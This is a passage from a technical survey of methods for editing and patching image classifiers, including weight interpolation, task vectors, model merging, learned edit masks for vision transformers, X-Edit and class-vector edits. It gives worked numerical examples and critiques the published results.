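At α = 0 the network is unchanged, and at α = 1 the edit applies in full.

For a rank-one edit, interpolation replaces Λ with αΛ. This scales the correction for every key by α, which weakens the edit without changing which inputs it affects. If fine-tuning has taught a network to associate snow with "police van", moving halfway back to the original weights halves that association along with any useful changes.

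Scaling down an edit by a factor α can still improve the balance between benefit and harm, because a classifier's answer depends on which score is highest. Suppose an edit raises the right class's score by 4 on a snowy picture that needed an increase of 1. On an unrelated noisy picture, it lowers the right class's lead, which was 0.7, by 1. The full edit corrects the snowy picture but causes an error on the noisy one. At α = 0.5, the changes are 2 and 0.5, so the classifier gets both right, as it would at any α between 0.25 and 0.7.

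When the new weights differ from the old ones in many layers, the effect of mixing them is harder to predict. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that performs no better than one with random weights. Mixing works when one network started from the other's weights and did not move too far from them, as Wortsman and colleagues found when fine-tuning CLIP.

The aim was to keep CLIP's unusual robustness to shifted images, which fine-tuning tends to reduce. For example, training only a new final layer for one CLIP model raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4%, but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted versions of the dataset from 73.3% to 71.8%. These included sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual positions. So changing even one layer can reduce robustness when that layer produces every prediction.

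WiSE-FT, a method from Wortsman and colleagues, fine-tunes the network and then mixes the result with the original. It raised accuracy over earlier methods by 4 to 6 points on the five shifted datasets and by 1.6 points on ImageNet itself. Wortsman and colleagues recommend a mixing coefficient of α = 0.5 when there is no information to guide the choice. On six other shifted datasets, including satellite images and wildlife photographs from new places, that setting raised accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over plain fine-tuning. It lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points on the data used for fine-tuning.

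Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) used this to correct CLIP in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*. Their method, PAINT, fine-tunes CLIP on a task it does badly but keeps the part of the network that turns class names into labels fixed, so that the result can still classify pictures by any names a user supplies. PAINT then sets α using held-out pictures from both the new task and one CLIP already does well, normally ImageNet. On nine tasks, accuracy rose by 15 to 60 points, and ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point.

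Some of the benefit extended to classes that were not used in fine-tuning. Ilharco and colleagues split each dataset's classes into two halves, patched CLIP on one half and tested it on the other. Accuracy on the unseen half improved for all nine datasets, by between 0.8 and 19.4 points. For house numbers, it rose from 72.8% to 88.9%. In another test, they patched CLIP on pictures of 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 objects, and its accuracy at counting 3, 7 or 10 objects rose from 59% to over 99%.

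They also patched CLIP against misleading labels by training it on pictures with words pasted onto them. This raised accuracy by 41 points on the real photographs that later became the PAINT test set, although none of their classes had appeared in training.

This is stronger evidence of generalisation from synthetic to real pictures than six objects labelled "iPod", but PAINT needs far more data than a concept edit. It normally trains for 2,000 steps of 128 pictures, or 256,000 pictures counting repeats. It also changes the network for a whole task, so its results do not show that interpolation would fix an edit made from three exemplars.

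Larger versions of CLIP lost less accuracy when patched, apparently because fine-tuning changed their features less. Convolutional versions did worse than vision transformers of similar size. VGG16 and ResNet-50, the convolutional networks used in much of the editing research, may therefore benefit less from interpolation than the best PAINT results suggest.

### Changing and mixing one layer

Brown and colleagues combined interpolation with their finding that smaller changes preserve more robustness. Their one-layer interpolation fine-tunes a single layer, then mixes its new weights with the old ones. The user can vary the mixing proportion, α, to trade success on the edited concept against robustness on everything else without retraining.

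Restricting the change to one layer makes the mixing easier to follow. For any key k,

((1 − α)W + αW′)k = (1 − α)Wk + αW′k

so a layer that only multiplies by its weights outputs an exact mixture of the old and new features. The remaining layers can still respond in a non-linear way, but nothing before the edited layer has changed. When many layers change together, each one receives inputs that the earlier changes have already altered.

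They also tried the method on three tasks from the work on patching CLIP. In MNIST the network reads handwritten digits, in SVHN it reads house numbers in street photographs, and in KITTI it judges the distance to a vehicle. Training one layer beat full fine-tuning in some but not all of the comparisons.

Training a single layer can be enough when the network already computes useful features and only has to combine them differently, but training a later layer cannot recover information that earlier layers discard. Restyled concepts suit single-layer editing because the network already recognises roads and wheels in their usual form, so the edit only has to connect a new appearance to those features.

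Choosing α, like choosing the layer, means measuring a trade-off, which requires test pictures for both the edited concept and the shifts the user expects. Tuning α only on sharp ImageNet photographs could select a value that looks safe on them but lowers accuracy on noisy pictures.

### Later work on mixed and merged networks

Interpolation is still common. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), for instance, tested it together with a training penalty that favours simpler functions. Without interpolation, the penalty improved fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and on all five shifted versions that WiSE-FT used.

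In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) compared the geometry of CLIP's features before and after fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the similarity to 0.40, and mixing the weights with WiSE-FT partly restored it, to 0.83.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each feature vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. After fine-tuning, only 19% of the dictionary features that had been active for a picture were still active. WiSE-FT raised this to 43%, so many of the original features stay inactive even where WiSE-FT restores accuracy on shifted images.

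Penalising changes to the final features during fine-tuning kept the similarity at 1.00 and preserved 67% of the dictionary features. Morelli and colleagues report that this penalty alone recovers most of the robustness. Their method also discourages previously inactive features from activating, and it matched or exceeded the best earlier methods on ImageNet and its shifted versions. For concept editing, this suggests protecting the old features during the edit, as C is meant to do, instead of relying on interpolation to repair the damage afterwards.

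Other researchers add and subtract task vectors, which are the differences between a fine-tuned network's weights and the original ones. Adding α times a task vector is the same as interpolating between the two sets of weights. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) studies such sums theoretically and links their success to how similar the tasks are. It also examines whether a sum of two task vectors works on a third task that neither vector came from.

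Testing on corrupted images can distinguish a general improvement from a narrow one. In a small experiment, *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) split the task vector for house numbers into one component shared with another task and one unique to house numbers. Both components improved accuracy on clean handwritten digits. On digits seen through simulated frosted glass, the shared component still helped, but the benefit of the unique one largely disappeared. The experiment covers only one kind of corruption and very simple pictures, but unlike the editing-task penalty, it measures improvement over the unmodified network on the corrupted images.

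Model merging combines several fine-tuned networks into one, and it offers a different view of the value of key statistics. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *RegMean++*, build on a method that merges each linear layer by the formula

W_M = (ΣGᵢ)⁻¹ ΣGᵢWᵢ

Here Wᵢ holds the weights of network i, and Gᵢ is the sum of the outer products of its layer inputs with themselves, with the off-diagonal entries reduced. Without that reduction, Gᵢ is the second-moment matrix C for network i.

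The formula gives each network more influence in the directions where its own inputs are larger. If G₁ is diag(9, 1) and G₂ is diag(1, 9), the merged layer's weights for the first input are a weighted average, 90% from network 1 and 10% from network 2, and the proportions are reversed for the second input. Interpolation uses the same α for all directions, whereas this method effectively chooses a separate one for each. If both networks receive the same inputs, G₁ and G₂ are equal and the formula reduces to a plain average.

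Key statistics made a large difference in model merging. For CLIP models merged from eight tasks, plainly averaging the weights gave an average accuracy of 66.3%. The original regression method reached 82.4%, and RegMean++, which recomputes the inputs as it merges each layer, reached 84.4%. The eight separate networks averaged 90.3%. These results are consistent with the success of direct low-rank editing without C, since merging has to reconcile large changes from tasks with very different inputs, whereas an edit makes one small change to one layer.

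Results for merged networks on corrupted images are less clear. Nguyen and colleagues found RegMean++ more robust than its predecessor under several kinds of shift. *SyMerge* (2024) applied seven corruptions at the highest strength to images from four tasks and found that training-free merging methods were vulnerable to them. Its own method, which trains a single layer, kept much higher accuracy. The two results are compatible, since RegMean++ can improve on an earlier method without training and still lose much of its accuracy.

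*Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* (2026) used the same seven kinds of corruption. Its method identifies which task a picture belongs to, then recovers the weights of the network specialised in that task. Accuracy on corrupted pictures was higher when the researchers supplied the correct task, so some of the loss came from choosing the wrong network. Impulse noise and Gaussian noise interfered most with that choice. A similar control would help show whether a concept edit fails under noise because the layer no longer detects the snowy road or because the right correction is no longer enough.

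### Removing a corruption as if it were a concept

A corruption can also be the target of an edit. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, treat corruptions from ImageNet-C as concepts to remove from a picture's final feature vector. They find a direction v of length one that separates corrupted pictures from clean ones, then subtract the part of the feature vector h that lies along it:

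h̄ = h − (vᵀh)v

They describe this as steering the features while the network runs, but a rank-one weight edit gives the same result. If the next layer multiplies by W, then

Wh̄ = (W − Wvvᵀ)h

so replacing W with W − Wvvᵀ removes the direction permanently. Unlike the edit for snowy roads, this one does not supply new features. It only deletes information, including anything useful that lies in the same direction.

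SwordBench tests edits to a classifier's features on pictures with and without the concept. For synthetic concepts, each altered picture has a clean original, and the accuracy on those originals is the target for the corrected features. The tests also cover natural biases in photographs of faces, skin lesions and animals. Zaigrajew and colleagues use the term "collateral damage" for worse performance on pictures that never contained the concept. Across their tests, a linear support vector machine found directions that separated concepts especially well, but removing those directions still caused some collateral damage, often more than removing directions from sparse autoencoders did. A direction that detects noise very well can also carry information that the classifier needs on clean pictures.

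## Editing a vision transformer from one misclassified image

When a classifier labels a photograph of a volleyball "basketball", the user may not know whether the ball, the net or the hall caused the mistake. Without knowing the cause, they cannot make the exemplar that a rank-one edit needs. In 2024, Yang and colleagues proposed a way to edit vision transformers using only a misclassified image and its correct label.

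Without the original picture, an edit loses most of the guidance that an exemplar provides. Fine-tuning on the label is still possible, but ViT-B/16, the transformer in their main experiments, has about 86 million weights and can easily overfit one picture. Yang and colleagues therefore restrict which weights fine-tuning may change, and train a second network to choose those weights for each picture. The edited weights are

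θ = θ₀ + m ⊙ Δ

where θ₀ holds the original weights, Δ is the change that fine-tuning makes, and m is a mask of ones and zeros. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a zero in the mask leaves a weight as it was.

### Narrowing the choice to three layers

Each of the 12 blocks in ViT-B/16 has an attention layer and a feedforward network. The feedforward network expands a vector of 768 numbers to 3,072 intermediate units, applies a non-linear function, and reduces the result back to 768 numbers.

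To find out where edits work best, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned either the attention layers or the feedforward networks in three consecutive blocks at a time. They used 100 photographs of volleyballs that the transformer had labelled as basketballs. Changing the attention layers damaged unrelated predictions, while changing the feedforward networks in blocks 8 to 10 gave the best balance between fixing similar mistakes and leaving other predictions unchanged.

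The same confusion is one of the 18 groups in their final benchmark, so the choice of blocks was not fully independent of the test. But this gives their method little advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, because they applied fine-tuning to the same blocks.

Even these three feedforward networks contain about 16.5% of the transformer's weights, so the mask selects whole intermediate units instead of single weights. Each network has 3,072 intermediate units and two weight matrices, which gives the mask 3 × 2 × 3,072 = 18,432 entries, each controlling 768 weights.

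### Learning where to edit from pasted patches

The network that chooses the mask is a hypernetwork, a network whose output helps determine another network's weights. Training it requires many examples of failures, and real ones take time to collect, so Yang and colleagues make artificial ones with CutMix, which pastes a patch from one photograph onto another. The patches are 48 to 128 pixels on a side and the photographs are 224 by 224 pixels, so most of the original object usually remains visible.

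Let x be the original photograph and x′ the copy with the patch. The patch tends to change the transformer's class probabilities, and the training task is to restore them. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

ℓ(θ) = Σ p(c | x; θ₀) log [p(c | x; θ₀) / p(c | x′; θ)]

The sum runs over all classes c. With two classes, if the transformer gives the right class a probability of 90% on the original and 60% on the copy, the error is 0.226. An edit that raises the 60% to 85% would reduce the error to 0.011.

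The rank-one edit uses a pair of pictures to determine what the edited layer should output. This method uses pairs to train the hypernetwork to identify which weights are useful for undoing a disturbance. A program makes these pairs at random, so users never have to make one themselves.

The full objective has two levels. If g is the hypernetwork and ψ its weights, training looks for the ψ that minimises

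ℓ(θ_T) + λ‖m‖₀, with m = g(x′; ψ)

where θ_T comes from T steps of masked gradient descent, starting from Δ₀ = 0:

Δ_t = Δ_{t−1} − α∇ℓ(θ_{t−1})

θ_t = θ₀ + m ⊙ Δ_t

The inner level keeps the mask fixed and makes T small corrections to the transformer, each with step size α. Yang and colleagues use T = 5. The outer level then adjusts the hypernetwork so that five corrections through its mask repair the prediction better. The term ‖m‖₀ counts the entries that the mask selects, and λ sets the penalty for each, so the hypernetwork also learns to select few entries.

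This objective doesn't measure the effect on unrelated pictures. It relies on the assumption that changing fewer weights does less harm. The second-moment matrix C in the rank-one edit protects existing behaviour more directly.

Training also needs two approximations. A steep smooth curve replaces the hard choice between one and zero, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, and the sum of the mask's entries replaces their count. To avoid computing gradients through all five corrections and the hypernetwork together, Yang and colleagues first optimise a mask for each pair directly, then train the hypernetwork to reproduce it. Training takes about nine hours on one graphics processor.

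To make an edit, the user passes the misclassified photograph to the hypernetwork, which scores every entry of the mask. Scores above a threshold become ones and the rest become zeros, so a higher threshold makes the edit smaller. Gradient descent then trains the weights marked with ones on the correct label. It stops when the transformer gives that label a probability of about 99%, or after 100 steps.

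The smallest edits in the main experiments change 0.83% of the transformer, or roughly 700,000 weights. That is about 300 times the 2,304 free parameters in the rank-one edit of a convolutional layer described earlier. With this many weights, gradient descent can still fit one picture in many ways, so whether the edit generalises must depend largely on which weights the mask selects.

### A benchmark of real and generated failures

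Yang and colleagues collected 2,354 photographs from Flickr that ViT-B/16 gets wrong. To find them, they looked for photographs on which its prediction and that of a stronger classifier were far apart in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The stronger classifier was a transformer of the same design and size, pretrained on CLIP's images and texts. It suggested the correct labels, and two of the researchers checked them. This search is efficient, but it favours mistakes that the stronger classifier avoids and misses those that both make.

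The photographs fall into 16 groups, each with one correct class and one wrong prediction. The smallest group has 49 photographs of umbrellas misclassified as restaurants, and the largest has 410 of jeeps misclassified as half-tracks. Other groups include ambulances misclassified as minibuses and unicycles misclassified as mountain bikes.

Two more groups contain synthetic images. One has 860 images in the style of oil paintings, from 22 classes, and the other has 1,092 images with stage lighting, from 32 classes.

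The locality test used 2,071 images near the unedited transformer's decision boundary, drawn from the ordinary ImageNet validation set, ImageNet-R and a collection of sketches. Most ordinary validation images are too easy because a small disturbance does not change the transformer's predictions for them. Scores on the borderline images therefore exaggerate the damage an edit would do in everyday use, but they show differences between methods more clearly.

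Each test starts from the original transformer and edits it with one image. The three measures are:

- The success rate is the share of edits after which the transformer classifies the editing image correctly.
- The generalisation rate is the accuracy on the other images in the same group, averaged over every choice of editing image. For the 410 jeeps, this means 410 edits with 409 test images each, or 167,690 checks. The overall figure averages the groups.
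- The locality rate is the share of borderline images on which the transformer keeps its prediction, averaged over all edits.

### Two meanings of "neighbouring image"

In the 16 natural groups, neighbouring images show the same class as the image used for the edit and were misclassified in the same way. For a jeep photograph, the neighbours are other jeeps that the transformer classified as half-tracks. The most informative test in the experiments with restyled concepts used other classes, such as scooters and fire trucks on snow. The natural groups have no such test, so a high generalisation rate there is closer to success on new images of the target class than to success across classes.

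An edit could even score well by making the model follow a crude rule, such as predicting "volleyball" whenever it would have predicted "basketball". All the neighbours in that group are volleyballs, so the rule would be right every time. The locality images should reveal that the edited model mislabels real basketballs, but there are only about two per ImageNet class. A few hundred correctly classified photographs of basketballs, half-tracks and the other classes the model had wrongly predicted would test this much better.

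In the two synthetic groups, neighbours share a style instead of a class, so an edit made from an oil painting of a stingray counts as generalising if the transformer then recognises an oil painting of a syringe. If the classes are roughly equal in size, about 96% of the neighbours in the oil painting group and 97% in the stage light group show a different class from the editing image. These groups therefore resemble the tests of restyled concepts on other classes, except that the style covers the whole picture.

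They are also hard for any method that learns from a label, because the label "stingray" doesn't train a transformer to recognise syringes better. Fine-tuning on restyled exemplars had the same weakness in the 2021 experiments.

### Most edits fix their own image

Correcting a single image proved easy, with success rates close to 100% for most methods. Generalising without disturbing other predictions was much harder. Yang and colleagues plot generalisation against locality as curves, and the methods failed in different ways:

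| Method | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-Patcher | Adds one neuron to the last feedforward network | Generalisation varied a lot between editing images |
| ROME | One matrix in the last feedforward network | Generalised poorly |
| LoRA | Low-rank changes to all attention layers | Kept other predictions but generalised poorly |
| KE and MEND | The last three feedforward networks, using changes that a hypernetwork produces | Low locality on natural images and poor generalisation on synthetic ones |
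| Learned mask | Selected units in blocks 8 to 10 | Best balance of generalisation and locality |

The learned mask also gave the best balance on ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer. The researchers ran this test only on the images that ViT-S/16 also misclassified, which were 65% of the natural images and all of the synthetic ones.

Raising the threshold so that fewer weights change improves locality but reduces generalisation, so no single point on the curve is best for every purpose. Averaging the masks from two or three editing images in the same group gave better results than using one image, so part of the difficulty comes from having only one.

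### Why ROME did badly

ROME, which applies the rank-one update to transformers, performed poorly in Yang and colleagues' experiments. They attribute this to ROME's design for language models. Their setup also differs from Santurkar and colleagues' 2021 experiments in ways that could explain much of the gap, so the result may not count against the edit tested in 2021.

Without a second picture to supply the new value v*, ROME has to search for a value that makes the transformer give the right label. The label guides this search much less than a second picture would.

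The location of the edit also matters. The researchers applied ROME to the last feedforward network, although their own search had favoured blocks 8 to 10 and ROME usually edits middle layers in language models. After the last feedforward network, only the class token affects the prediction, so an edit there can act only through a vector that summarises the whole image and cannot target the position of a concept.

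Using C may make this worse when there is only one picture. Suppose the key has two parts of equal length, one shared by all volleyball pictures and one specific to this photograph. If the layer uses the common direction four times as often as either picture's specific direction, the entries of C are 4 for the common part and 1 for each specific part. By the earlier formula, another volleyball picture then receives 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the correction. Without C it would receive half. Giving more weight to unusual directions protects other pictures, but with one picture those directions may be the details of that photograph.

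The benchmark therefore shows that ROME is a poor choice when the user has one image and its label, but not how a rank-one edit would perform on a vision transformer if the user marked the concept and supplied a restyled copy of the image.

### Learned masks and random masks

Some of a mask's benefit could come simply from changing fewer weights. Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned masks with random ones of the same size. Random masks worked about as well as fine-tuning with a penalty that pushes small changes to zero, but they became clearly worse than learned masks when the edit changed less than 1.65% of the transformer.

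The masks were also specific to the kind of mistake. At the smallest edit size, masks for images in the same group overlapped substantially, much more than masks for images in different groups.

The mask may not show where the transformer stores the confusion between volleyballs and basketballs. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes a language model in which edits to 16 attention heads seemed to be very strong evidence that those heads were responsible for truthfulness, but the localisation clearly failed. The comparison with random masks shows that the learned masks select good weights to change, but other weights might work as well.

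The hypernetwork can be quite simple, since reducing it from five attention blocks to one made no noticeable difference. Replacing the pasted patches with adversarial images, which use tiny calculated changes to every pixel, took more computation and did not improve the results. Yang and colleagues say they do not know why training on pasted patches carries over to real failures.

### Editing attention heads instead

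Later researchers disagree about which part of the transformer to edit. Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, found that attention layers influence predictions more than feedforward networks do. They identify the attention heads most responsible for a mistake and remove the corresponding features. They then learn a projection, a matrix that adjusts the image's final features, to limit the effect on unrelated images. They report better generalisation and locality than earlier methods for editing vision transformers.

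This is compatible with the finding that fine-tuning attention layers harms locality. If attention influences predictions more, changing it freely will disturb more predictions, while removing a few selected features may disturb only the predictions that depend on those features.

In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) also find and switch off attention heads, in this case heads in CLIP's vision transformer that carry misleading associations, much as others did with the heads that read text. They also identify heads with useful information for the task and use features from them to strengthen the classification. Their method starts from a known bias rather than from one misclassified image.

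An edit made from a single example can generalise better when it starts from what the network has already learned. *Let's Split Up* (2026) edits video classifiers to divide one broad category into several narrower ones. A text encoder, a network that turns descriptions into vectors, helps to set initial weights for the new categories before any video example is available. After fine-tuning on one example, starting from these weights improved generality by 4.4% over copying the broad category's weights and by 7.8% over random weights, with no change in locality. The task adds categories instead of correcting a mistake, but the result suggests that good initial weights can make up for some of the missing examples.

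### X-Edit and directions that other images do not use

The learned mask protects other predictions only indirectly. *X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit constraint for transformers that classify medical images. It restricts an edit to directions that the model does not use for a set of correctly classified images.

Liu and colleagues first choose which layers to edit by causal tracing, a method Meng and colleagues used to locate facts in language models. Liu and colleagues add random noise to the vectors for a misclassified image's patches, which disrupts the prediction. They then rerun the model with the same noise, restoring the clean output of one feedforward network each time, and measure how far the probability of the correct label recovers. They do this with 32 noisy versions of each image and edit the three layers with the largest recovery.

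The next step uses 500 anchor images, which are training images that the transformer classifies correctly. Let K₀ be the matrix of their class-token vectors as these enter the layer. K₀K₀ᵀ is then a second-moment matrix, like C in the rank-one edit but built from anchors alone. Its eigenvectors are the directions in which the anchors vary, and its eigenvalues measure how strongly the anchors use each one. X-Edit keeps only the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01 and builds a projection P onto them. The new weights are

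W_new = W + ΔP

For any anchor key k, Pk is close to zero, so ΔPk is too, and the layer's output barely changes. The rank-one edit penalises changes in common directions, whereas X-Edit prevents them almost entirely.

If the layer receives 768 numbers, as in ViT-B/16, 500 anchors can occupy at most 500 directions, leaving at least 268 for the edit. More anchors protect more behaviour but leave fewer directions for corrections.

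The last step computes Δ. A few gradient steps first find values V₁ that would correct the misclassified images. If K₁ holds the keys of those images and K_p the keys from earlier edits, X-Edit minimises

|(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁|² + |ΔPK_p|² + |ΔP|²

The three terms ask for the right new values, little change to earlier edits and a small change overall. A formula gives the solution directly:

Δ = RK₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁

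A first edit with one image gives that image a share u²/(1 + u²) of the requested correction, where u is the length of the part of the image's key that lies in the permitted directions. The share is half if u is 1 and 90% if u is 3. An image whose key lies entirely in the anchors' directions cannot be corrected at all, which could be a problem for misclassified images that closely resemble correctly classified ones.

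The constraint's mathematical guarantee covers only the anchors' class-token vectors, although Liu and colleagues describe it as ensuring that edits leave existing knowledge undisturbed. The same feedforward network also processes every patch's vector, and later attention layers can carry changes in those vectors back to the class token. Images outside the anchor set have no exact protection.

### Results on medical images

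The evaluation covered two liver fibrosis staging tasks and four collections from MedMNIST, a set of medical image benchmarks. The table gives the change in test accuracy in percentage points, followed by the number of editing images corrected.

| Task | Test images | Fine-tuning | Learned mask | X-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 3,421 | −0.94; 14 of 14 | −3.27; 12 of 14 | −0.36; 14 of 14 |
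| Skin lesions | 2,005 | −4.04; 93 of 93 | −28.38; 77 of 93 | −1.00; 92 of 93 |
| Abdominal organs | 17,778 | −0.03; 3 of 3 | +0.06; 3 of 3 | +0.23; 3 of 3 |
| Retina | 400 | −3.50; 38 of 38 | −9.25; 27 of 38 | −0.50; 38 of 38 |
| Liver, stages 1–3 or 4 | 141 | −29.79; 11 of 11 | −33.33; 6 of 11 | −5.68; 11 of 11 |
| Liver, stage 1 or 2–4 | 141 | −56.74; 8 of 8 | 0.00; 1 of 8 | −4.25; 8 of 8 |

X-Edit corrected 166 of the 167 editing images and usually reduced accuracy far less than the alternatives. On the first liver task, it even lost less accuracy than retraining on the whole dataset, which lost 11.35 points. With only 141 test images, though, each image accounts for 0.7 points. Editing more layers or taking more optimisation steps fixed more errors but lowered accuracy further, while adding anchors reduced the accuracy loss.

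The learned mask did much worse here than on its own benchmark. Yang and colleagues designed it for editing with one image at a time and left edits with many images to future work. The medical tests required up to 93 corrections, so the poor results are more a sign that the method works badly for many edits than evidence against its results on single images.

The corrected images in the table are the same ones X-Edit used to make the edits. Liu and colleagues report no separate score for similar mistakes on new images, and the test results give little evidence that the corrections spread. Fixing 92 skin-lesion errors lowered test accuracy by a full percentage point, or about 20 images. Accuracy rose only on the organ task, by about 41 images after three corrections. The edits may also have fixed some test errors in the other tasks, but introduced more new ones.

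The editing and test images came from the same collections as the training images. Liu and colleagues say medical classifiers need editing partly because imaging equipment changes, but they did not test an edited transformer on images from another source. An edit that fixes errors on images from one scanner could fail on images from another, or reduce accuracy there by more than the table shows.

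X-Edit makes it safer to correct many images, but each correction still starts from a single mistake. In 2025, Kim and Do had already criticised earlier classifier editing for being largely limited to correcting images one at a time.

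## Editing every image of a class at once with class vectors

Correcting images one at a time is a slow way to fix a fault that affects a whole class. In October 2025, Kim and Do published a method that uses class vectors to change how a classifier treats all images of one class. A class vector represents how training shifted the average features of that class.

### What a class vector measures

Computing a class vector takes two versions of the same network, one from before fine-tuning on a task and one from after it. The user runs images of class c through both, stops just before the head, and averages the feature vectors. The class vector is the difference between the two averages:

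κ_c = mean of f(s; θ_ft) − mean of f(s; θ_pre)

Here s runs over the images of the class, and θ_pre and θ_ft are the weights before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves the average for "bus" from (1, 1) to (4, 0), the class vector is (3, −1). Subtracting this vector from the new average reverses the average effect of fine-tuning on buses, but the vector does not capture how individual buses differ.

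Subtracting a task vector, by contrast, affects every class in the task. Kim and Do compared the two methods by making ViT-B/16 forget one handwritten digit at a time. Subtracting the task vector left an average accuracy of 20.0% on the target digit and 8.8% on the others, about what a network would score by giving the same answer for every image. Subtracting the class vector left 0% on the target digit and 99.7% on the others.

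### Shifting the features or changing the weights

An edit adds a vector z_edit, built from class vectors, to an image's features. To forget a class, Kim and Do use −1.5κ_c. To turn class 1 into class 2, they use κ₂ − κ₁. For buses on snow, they use

z_edit = λ(κ_snowy bus − κ_bus), with λ = −1

The training-free version does not change the weights. The head receives r + βz_edit instead of the image's feature vector r. The gate β is 1 if the cosine similarity between r and the class average is above a threshold, normally 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

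With a linear head, the new scores are Wr + b + Wz_edit, so the edit adds the same amounts to the scores of every image that passes the gate. Without the gate, the edit would be equivalent to adding Wz_edit to the head's constants b.

Suppose ordinary buses have average features of (4, 0) and snowy ones (3, 3), and that the earlier network gave both groups average features of (1, 1). The class vectors are (3, −1) and (2, 2), and z_edit is (1, −3). Let the "bus" score be the first feature, and the "snowplough" score be half the first feature plus 0.8 times the second. A new snowy bus at (2.5, 2.5) scores 2.5 for "bus" and 3.25 for "snowplough". The edit moves it to (3.5, −0.5), and the scores become 3.5 and 1.35, so the classifier now labels it a bus.

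But a real snowplough at (3, 4) also passes the gate, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the bus average. Its bus score rises from 3 to 4 and its snowplough score falls from 4.7 to 2.8, so the classifier now calls it a bus. The gate can also miss the worst errors, because snow can make a bus so unlike the average bus that it doesn't pass.

The permanent version trains a few layers near the end of the network to produce the shifted features:

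θ_edit = the θ that minimises |f(x; θ) − (f(x; θ_ft) + z_edit)|²

The published algorithm is cruder than this formula. It averages the features of a few reference images, often just one, adds z_edit, and trains the network to map every training image of the class to that same point. The error covers only images of the edited class, so it doesn't penalise changes to how the network represents images of other classes.

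Kim and Do advertise edits that take under 1.5 seconds and train fewer than 1,500 parameters, but the two figures come from different edits. Making the classifier forget a digit took 2.5 seconds and meant training about 1,500 parameters. The snow edit took 1.2 seconds but meant training 4.7 million.

### Whether features move in straight lines

The theory assumes that when the weights move in a straight line from their old values to their new ones, the features of a class also move in a straight line. Scaling κ_c would then imitate partial fine-tuning. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for networks fine-tuned from the same starting point on different tasks. Mixing the weights of two such networks gave roughly the same features as mixing their features directly.

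Kim and Do argue that the pattern must hold even more closely between a network and its own fine-tuned copy, because their weights are closer together. Their proof compares two upper limits on the deviation from a straight line. A smaller upper limit does not guarantee a smaller deviation, since the deviation could be 1.5 where the limit is 2 and 0.5 where the limit is 5. Their numerical check replaces the network's real loss with an artificial quadratic function, so it is weak evidence about real networks.

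An experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives better support. They added 0.4 times a task vector to the weights of one copy of a pretrained network and subtracted the same amount from the weights of another. The average of the two altered networks' features was close to the pretrained network's features.

The assumption matters less for the snow edit. There, Kim and Do use an untrained network as the "before" version and an ImageNet classifier as the "after" version. Zhou and colleagues found that linearity grew stronger with more pretraining, so the assumption has the least support when the starting network is untrained. But if the untrained network gives snowy and ordinary buses similar average features, its contribution cancels, as it did in the example, leaving only the average difference between snowy and ordinary buses in the trained classifier. The edit works if that difference is similar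 for most buses, regardless of the path training took.

Kim and Do also prove that infinitely many weight changes can produce a given feature shift. The proof treats one image at a time, but a useful edit must use a single weight change to shift all images of one class and leave images of other classes alone. An image's feature vector has several hundred entries, so exact targets for two or three images could already impose as many constraints as 1,500 parameters can satisfy.

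### Whether classes can change independently

Kim and Do argue from neural collapse that editing one class does not affect the others. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes this pattern: late in training, the features of each class's images gather around the class average, and the class averages spread out evenly. Kim and Do calculate from this that the cosine between a class vector and another class's average has a magnitude of about 1/(k − 1) for k classes, or 0.11 for ten classes and 0.02 for 47.

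Kim and Do checked the even spread by centring the class averages of five datasets and measuring the cosines between them. The reported values almost exactly match the theoretical −1/(k − 1) for k classes. But if the centred averages have equal lengths, the mean cosine over all pairs is −1/(k − 1) however they are arranged. For example, if four vectors have equal lengths and two point left and two right, two pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have −1, which gives a mean of −1/3. If the reported values are means, they are almost no evidence of an even spread. Kim and Do also list a ratio of two lengths that is negative for four of the five datasets, which is impossible.

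Neural collapse may not extend to new images either. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found that it often occurs on training images but not on test images.

The forgetting experiments test independence more directly. Kim and Do made ViT-B/16 forget the first five classes of each of five datasets, one class at a time. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

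| Dataset | Classes | Other classes, before | Other classes, features shifted | Other classes, weights changed | Forgotten class, features shifted | Forgotten class, weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 10 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 96.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 10 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 43 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 93.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
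| RESISC45, aerial scenes | 45 | 96.8 | 94.6 | 90.7 | 28.2 | 10.0 |
| DTD, textures | 47 | 82.3 | 78.1 | 72.9 | 13.5 | 15.2 |

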